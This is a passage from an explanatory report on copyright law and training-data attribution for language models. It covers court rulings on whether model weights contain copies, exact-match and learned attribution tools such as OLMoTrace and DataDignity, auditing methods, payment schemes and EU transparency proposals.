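Cohen proves that differentially private training achieves this if the data set is "golden", which means roughly that no two items derive from the same protected work. The condition matters because differential privacy limits how much any single training item can change the probabilities of the possible trained models, which would do little to protect a passage with a hundred copies in the data.

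Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann object that near access-freeness gets the law wrong, because it is no defence that you would have copied the work from somewhere else. A safe model trained without the novel's own file might still reproduce the novel from a fan site. Cohen's version avoids some of this problem by also removing derived works, but someone then has to work out which of billions of documents derive from which works. Critics doubt that this is feasible for the data used to train large models, and Cohen accepts that their concern is justified.

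Niva Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that copyright can't be reduced to privacy. Cohen fairly replies that neither proposal claims it can, but the objection still applies to anyone who treats a limit on influence as a copyright rule. A strict limit would stop a model from learning the Beinecke's opening year from a single page, although the law allows that. Meeting the mathematical standard also wouldn't necessarily protect a user in court. Because copyright infringement generally doesn't require fault, Cohen proposes that model providers compensate users in some cases.

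### Whether the weights contain a copy

All of these proposals concern what a model produces, but there is a separate dispute about the model itself. If the weights contain a copy of the novel, creating the model involved copying it, and so does downloading the weights onto a company server. Lemley and Cooper explain that this would hold even if nobody ever asked the model for the novel, though fair use might excuse the copying. If the weights contain only information from which a model can assemble the text, an output may infringe but the model probably doesn't.

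In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue that, under copyright law, a model is a copy of any text it has memorized. They count a text as memorized when it is possible to reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. Memorization happens during training, so a user who extracts the text reveals a copy that was already there. Cooper and Grimmelmann also reject the comparison with a video recorder, which handles every film equally well, because a model is much better at producing some texts than others.

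Haviv and colleagues accept that a model's weights hold information about the training data but deny that this makes them a copy. They compare the weights to an encrypted file whose key nobody has. The file contains as much information as the original but arguably isn't a copy, because nobody can get the work out of it. Courts have treated PDF and MP3 files as copies because ordinary software reproduces the work from them exactly. Extracting text from a model, however, is unreliable and often requires the person to supply part of the answer. In one study, researchers recovered passages of *The Great Gatsby* by prompting with other passages from it.

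The encryption comparison is weak where extraction is easy. Lemley and Cooper illustrate the Llama 3.1 result with the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", which the model continues in the novel's own words. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text each time. A prompt of nine words or fewer can't contain a novel, so nearly all the wording must have come from the weights.

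For less firmly memorized texts, whether the model counts as containing a copy can depend on how someone runs it. If the model gives each correct token of a 1,000-token passage a probability of 0.99, it reproduces the passage every time with greedy decoding. If it samples tokens according to their probabilities, it reproduces the whole passage about once in 23,000 attempts. The weights are identical in both cases, so it is odd to say that they contain a copy in only one of them.

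Lemley and Cooper think that courts will nevertheless take a functional approach and find a copy only where the work is easy to extract. They call this unsatisfying as policy but the most likely result under current law. Cooper still accepts the opposing view's main premise, that memorized text is in the model, and he helped write the strongest statement of it. Lemley formerly represented defendants in three of the AI cases they discuss. The US Copyright Office says that anything contained in a model's weights is a fixed copy, but American courts have not decided this. They have rejected only the broader claim that a model is automatically a derivative of everything in its training data.

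Attribution could help with the factual side of this dispute. Haviv and colleagues worry that output that seems to come from storage may instead come from the prompt or general knowledge of the language. Giving the same prompt to a model trained without the work would show how much of the output these two sources can explain. But the experiment can't determine how easy extraction must be before the weights legally count as a copy.

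### Song lyrics in Munich and photographs in London

Two European courts ruled on the question within a week of each other in November 2025. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, Germany's main music rights society sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics, and that these copies and the chatbot's outputs infringed copyright.

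OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular training texts and that users were responsible for what they prompted. The court relied on research showing that language models can memorize training data and on a comparison of the lyrics with the outputs. The prompts were simple, and the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be chance. The court also held that the EU exception for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections) didn't cover memorized lyrics, and that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible for the outputs.

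None of this required influence scores. Ruling out chance serves the same purpose as a comparison with an untrained model. It works well for a whole verse but would work poorly for a short refrain made of common phrases, which tests by Tiwari and colleagues suggest a model might produce anyway. The judgment was open to appeal when the court gave it, and OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps.

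In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London reached the opposite result on 4 November. Getty, a photo agency, had sued over Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. By the end of the trial it had dropped its main claims about training and outputs, partly because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still claimed that Stability had imported an "infringing copy", the model itself, into the UK. The judge accepted that something intangible could be such a copy, but held that a model that doesn't store or reproduce the photographs isn't one.

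Expert testimony about how the model works was central to that finding. Getty had produced images bearing its trademark, but Haviv and colleagues point out that it used prompts imitating the wording of its real captions, which the court recognized as a limitation.

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich court considered nine texts and matching outputs, while the London court ruled on a claim about the model as a whole, after Getty had dropped its claim about outputs. Researchers have extracted some training images from Stable Diffusion, so a case built on those images might have gone differently. Getty has appealed on the import question and, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, was to ask the Court of Appeal in 2026 to find Stability liable for infringing its copyright.

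### Dolphins at Lake Balaton

The first generative AI case to reach the EU's highest court, *Like Company v. Google*, may not settle the status of weights either. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, complains that Google's Gemini chatbot reused its news articles, and relies on a separate EU right for press publishers rather than copyright in the articles. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the publisher's one example, an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton.

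When a user asked Gemini to summarise an article, it described a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. A pool of that size would hold 1,875. The article mentioned no pool, so these details can't be expression taken from it, whatever their source.

Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026, which the court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarizes. In his view, the publishers' right covers an article's form of expression but not its facts. A chatbot's answer can infringe if it recognisably reuses that form of expression to the point where the reader no longer needs the original. It can also matter whether the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall. Rijo reports that paraphrasing alone doesn't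 make an answer lawful, but Szpunar doubts that the dolphin summary meets the test for infringement.

*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) treats Gemini's fetching of web pages while it answers as the relevant use. A record of the pages it retrieved would identify the source far more directly than training data attribution, which looks for influence in the weights. Szpunar found no evidence that Google had used Like Company's articles for training, and he advised the court to reject the questions about training as hypothetical. He added that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works. He cautioned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. His opinion doesn't bind the judges, who are still deliberating.

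## Auditing where an output came from

A publisher that asks whether a model's answer came from one of its books may be asking whether the book was in the training data, whether the answer resembles the book, or whether the model would have answered differently without it. Wührl and colleagues divide attribution methods in much the same way, and expect the choice between them to lead to very different outcomes for writers, users and AI companies.

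| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The work was in the training data | The developer's records, or a search of the full data | Whether the model retained anything from it |
| The output resembles the work | A comparison of the two texts | Whether the resemblance has another cause |
| The output depended on the work | A comparison with a model that had no access to the work or anything derived from it | Whether the output contains anything recognisable from it |

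Most works in a training set don't resemble a given output. An output can also resemble a work that the model never trained on, for instance because both quote the same proverb. Even if the model did train on a work that the output resembles, this doesn't show that the output depends on that work, since the model may have learned the same words from a hundred other pages. An output can also depend on a work that it doesn't resemble, such as a geometry lesson that taught the model a skill it used in the answer.

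A model's output can depend on a work that was not in its training data, unless "depend" means that removing the work from that data would change the output. The model can pick up a novel's plot from reviews or from text that another model wrote. It can also read a page while it answers, as Szpunar presumed Gemini had done in the Like Company case. An auditor should therefore ask for a log of retrieved pages before looking for influence in the weights.

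What counts as resemblance varies by field. Wührl and colleagues suggest that programmers may care about a shared algorithm, academics about a shared claim, and novelists about style. Most automatic similarity measures don't distinguish between these, and identical wording is the easiest resemblance to check.

### Searching for exact matches

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that searches a model's entire training data for the wording of its response. It works with the OLMo models, whose data are public. For the 32-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, that means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The search has five steps:

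1. Find every stretch of the response that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. A stretch can't continue past a full stop or line break.
2. Multiply together how common each token in a stretch is, and keep the stretches with the lowest results, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. This favours long stretches with unusual words.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
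4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge excerpts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, the word-search formula, using the user's prompt and the response together as the query.

To make the first step fast, the developers list every position in the training text in advance, sorted by the text that follows it, as a dictionary sorts words. For each token in the response, the program looks up where the text starting at that token would fall in the list. The longest match must be next to that place, so one lookup per token is enough. An average response of 458 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds on a machine with 40 terabytes of storage and no graphics processors.

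These matches are good evidence that the training data contains the same wording, but much weaker evidence that the model got the wording from the matched document. When OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool matched "I'm going on an adventure" to fan fiction about hobbits. The line is well known from the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, so the fan fiction may well have borrowed it too.

In another example, OLMo solved a competition problem that required counting the ways to choose 4 things from 10. The tool found the same calculation, ending in 210, in the model's fine-tuning data. Liu and colleagues present this as a way to trace mathematical ability, but the match doesn't show whether OLMo remembered the result or worked it out, because a model that can do the calculation would write much the same line. Liu and colleagues chose exact matching because they assumed that texts with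 the same wording are likely to be influential, but they warn users not to treat the matches as causes of the output or as citations for it.

An exact search can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts a match and leaves short fragments that many documents share. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's mean reciprocal rank was 30 to 45 percentage points below that of a competing method, although it did better on snippets of 7 tokens. Changing the names in a plagiarized story would cause the same problem.

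### Telling support from resemblance

Researchers need to know an answer's source to test whether a method can find it when the answer doesn't copy the source's wording. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) made sure they knew the source by having three language models write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and events that don't exist. They trained nine open chat models, with about 1 to 8 billion weights each, on these articles and variants of them. They also wrote five short questions about each article and kept the questions out of the training text.

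Some of the variants state the same facts in new wording or a new setting, and these count as correct sources. Others, called anti-documents, keep the article's subject and much of its wording but delete or change the facts that answer the questions. Suppose an article says that a fictional engineer finished a lighthouse in 1871, and a question asks for the year. An anti-document might describe the engineer and the lighthouse at length without giving the date, so it wouldn't support the answer.

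The researchers asked each question plainly and in four disguised forms. They compared eleven text-search methods, most based on text embeddings, with two methods of their own. SteerFuse combines text embeddings with a comparison between the model's answer and its internal activations on each document. ScoringModel is a small network trained to match responses to their sources, with anti-documents among the wrong answers. The researchers trained it on 80 percent of the articles and tested it on the rest.

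The table shows how often a correct source appeared in the top ten, averaged over the nine models. The text-search column uses whichever of the eleven methods did best for each model and type of question.

| How the question was asked | Best text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 56% | 69% | 77% |
| With words replaced according to a key | 39% | 31% | 44% |
| Inside a role-play | 43% | 50% | 63% |
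| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 37% | 47% | 59% |
| Indirectly | 12% | 15% | 18% |

ScoringModel beat the best text search in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and question type, which is good evidence that a system can learn to recognise sources more accurately than by general text similarity. But it still missed the source more than four times out of five for indirect questions. It also needs thousands of responses with known sources to train on, which an auditor of a commercial model wouldn't have.

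The comparison of eleven methods omits strong competitors such as BM25, which did well in earlier tests of fact tracing, and includes no gradient-based methods. The top-ten measure also makes the anti-documents an easier test than they seem, because a method gets the same credit whether it ranks the anti-document first and the real article second or the other way round. Li and colleagues report a similar advantage for ScoringModel when only the top result counts, which is a better test of whether it distinguishes support from resemblance.

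A document can support an answer without the model having depended on it. The models also trained on the anti-documents, and one of these could have influenced an answer by teaching the model the engineer's name. The benchmark still counts that document as wrong because it doesn't contain the answer. Nobody retrained a model without a particular article to see whether the answer changed. Li and colleagues therefore describe a high rank as evidence of support, not as a definite claim about what caused the output.

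### One audit of three outputs

Suppose an auditor examines three of a model's answers: the Gettysburg Address, the Beinecke Library's opening year and the slope of −1. The auditor can search the training data for each answer but lacks the resources to retrain the model.

The search finds thousands of copies of the speech. The prompt contained only the opening, and the continuation is too long and distinctive to match by chance, so the model must have learned it from some of those copies. The auditor can therefore identify the work but not the specific files the model learned it from. OLMoTrace would show ten copies chosen at random, and calling any of them the source would be a mistake. For a copyrighted novel, identifying the work may be all the author needs.

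In the library example, suppose the search finds six pages that give the year 1963. The auditor should first ask the question in several ways and check how much probability the model gives to the correct year, in case the answer was a lucky guess. If the probability is high each time, the six pages as a group are the likely source. They may not be the only source, because a model could also infer the year from a page about the library's fiftieth anniversary in 2013. If the search had found only one page giving the year, the auditor could name it as the probable source, but would need a removal test to say that the answer depended on it.

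For the slope, the auditor searches for the points (93, 28) and (74, 47) in several formats and finds no matches. The model then solves 46 out of 50 new slope problems. This is good evidence that the model has a general skill, but not that it used the skill here, since −1 is also an easy guess. Phrases such as "the slope of the line" will match many pages, but those matches don't help show where the answer came from.

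| Output | What the auditor could write | What the auditor shouldn't write |
|---|---|---|
| The speech | "The model recites Lincoln's speech, which appears in thousands of training documents. We cannot identify which copies it learned from." | "The model copied this web page." |
| The library year | "Six training pages state this year and probably supplied it. We have not tested what happens without them." | "The answer comes from the page with the highest score." |
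| The slope | "We found no copy of this problem, and the model can solve new ones. We cannot name a particular source." | "The model worked this out without using anyone's text." |

The auditor names no particular document for the speech because many copies of its one author's work exist, and none for the slope because thousands of unrelated authors may have helped teach the model about slopes. An audit that reported only "no single source" for both would hide this difference in authorship, which matters to anyone with a claim.

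The auditor should also decline to name a source when the search covers only part of the training data, or when reasonable methods point to different documents. In either case, the audit should state that the answer may still have a source.

### Closed data, cost and the choice of method

Most auditors couldn't do even this limited audit, because commercial developers don't open their training data to outsiders. EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of that data. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the summary should list the top 10 percent of the web domains they collected from, with a lower threshold for small companies. A novelist's own website would probably fall below the cut-off. Even if it were listed, the domain name wouldn't identify the works on the site.

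An outsider without access to the training data can ask the model to complete an unpublished or little-known passage, or test whether it assigns a higher probability to the original order of a set of items than to a shuffled one. Success suggests that the model trained on the text or on pages that quote it, but failure shows very little, because a model can train on a book without being able to reproduce it.

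Even if the training data were open, computation would still limit audits. A search for matching words takes seconds, but computing gradient scores for all the data, or running a single removal test, takes about as much computation as training the model. An auditor on a limited budget will therefore usually have good evidence that an output resembles training data but little evidence that it depends on that data, and may be tempted to present resemblance as dependence.

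Developers could make dependence easier to measure by designing models for it. Wührl and colleagues describe a design by Shi and co-workers in which separate parts of a model, called experts, each train on one owner's data. A router sets how much each expert contributes to an output, which shows whose data the model drew on. This method can trace an output to a whole collection but not to individual pages. It also measures how much the model used an expert, which may differ from how the answer would have changed without that owner's data.

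The easiest way to get a desired result is to choose the method after seeing the results. Schoenegger and Roth found that word searches and gradient methods often rank documents differently. For the same model, an author could search for exact matches and report every copy of a famous passage, while a developer could remove one copy, retrain, and truthfully report that nothing changed.

An audit is more convincing if the parties agree, before anyone sees a result, on the method, the documents to remove and how large an effect must be to count. They could also test the method on invented pages added to the training data, as in DataDignity, to learn how often it identifies the wrong source. The auditor should report every method tried, including those that found nothing.

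### Deciding what to credit

Even a reliable audit doesn't settle what a writer should receive. Wührl and colleagues argue that no single method of attribution can suit everyone, because people want different things from it. A novelist may want payment, an academic may want citations, and a reader may want to check a claim. Their framework has three steps:

1. Identify the people affected and the particular use of the model, such as answering questions about the news.
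2. Have them negotiate what attribution should achieve.
3. Agree on what to attribute, how to establish the link, and how to choose among many possible sources.

For the last choice, they suggest crediting only fairly rare elements and preferring the oldest source, so that nobody gains by publishing copies. They also give more weight to a source if the output reuses an element in a similar context, and would choose at random only if many candidates remain. These rules assign credit without identifying what caused the output, since the model may have learned very little from the oldest copy of a poem.

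The framework also depends on the parties having comparable bargaining power, and Wührl and colleagues acknowledge that they often don't. They point to a deal in Denmark as a sign that organised groups can do better. ProRata, an AI company, agreed terms with a body that represents 99 percent of the country's news organisations. The price isn't public, but ProRata advertises a half share of revenue for its partners. Its service retrieves news articles to answer questions, so it can credit those articles without computing influence scores.

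### Paying for the model or for the output

A payment scheme for training text could reward influence on the model as a whole or on each output. Han and colleagues warn that raw influence scores mix the two. If a few training examples score highly for almost every output, part of almost every payment goes to them, regardless of what the user asked for.

Suppose a music service sets aside €1 for each of 100 outputs and divides it among tracks in proportion to their influence scores. Track A scores 3 for every output. Track B scores 6 for one output and zero for the others. Track A earns €99.33 and track B earns 67 cents. If the service first subtracts each track's average score and pays only for what remains above zero, track B earns €1, track A earns nothing, and €99 remains unspent.

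Neither result is obviously fair. Track A may have taught the model something all its music needs, or its gradient may happen to match a feature all the outputs share. Han and colleagues compare global influence to a general payment for training that some legal scholars have proposed. Payment for specific influence would also depend on how the service groups its outputs.

Paying by output could also mean that a novelist whose book is copied many times in the training data earns less than one whose book appears once, because duplicates reduce one another's influence. Treating all the copies as one work would help if someone can find them. Another proposal uses Shapley values, which average how much a contributor adds across all possible groups of other contributors. Identical copies would then share the credit equally, but Wührl and colleagues point out that the calculation requires retraining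 the model on many subsets of the data.

A general payment avoids these measurements and can cover general skills, which have no particular source. But unless it uses some measure of value, a page the model learned nothing from earns as much as one it reproduces verbatim. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes a collective payment tied to training. The organisation argues that individual licences can't cover most of the content models train on and mainly benefit the largest rights holders.

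Wührl and colleagues imagine a service for fiction writers that combines both kinds of payment. Authors would receive a licence fee when a developer trains on their work, and a very small payment whenever the model suggests something close to a rare element of it. The second payment would depend on similarity rather than influence, which is easier for a writer to check, but it could go to an author whose book the model never used for that suggestion.

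### Who has to prove that a work was used

On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution on these questions, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. It calls for an itemised list of every protected work used in training, and for detailed records of the pages that AI companies collect to answer questions. It asks the Commission to look for a way to pay for past uses, but opposes a flat fee that would license everything worldwide. Parliament wants rights holders and developers to negotiate payments in proportion to the value of the content, but the resolution doesn't endorse payment by influence score.

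Parliament also wants courts to presume that a developer that doesn't meet the transparency requirements used the protected works in question for training or for answering users. The developer could rebut this with evidence. A rights holder who won, with or without the presumption, could also recover reasonable legal costs from the developer.

The presumption would mainly help a novelist overcome the first obstacle, which is that the developer holds the records. Because it concerns use, it would give her no evidence that a particular output resembled her book or depended on it. It also would not settle whether the use was unlawful, since an exception such as the one for text and data mining might apply.

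The Commission hasn't committed to the presumption. In its reply, it promised to explore further ways for rights holders to get the information they need and to investigate measures to strengthen their position in enforcement. It then opened a consultation on copyright and AI, which closed on 3 November 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026).

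*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, counts such a presumption among the major barriers to data access. Biga argues that lawmakers can protect authors when a model produces an output, not only when a developer trains on their work. That is true, but an author who sues over an output usually has to show that the developer had access to her work, so she needs the same records.

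Requiring developers to prove that a work was not in their training data is reasonable, because a developer with good records can do so with little effort. Requiring them to prove that an output did not depend on a work would be much harder to justify, since that could mean retraining the model.
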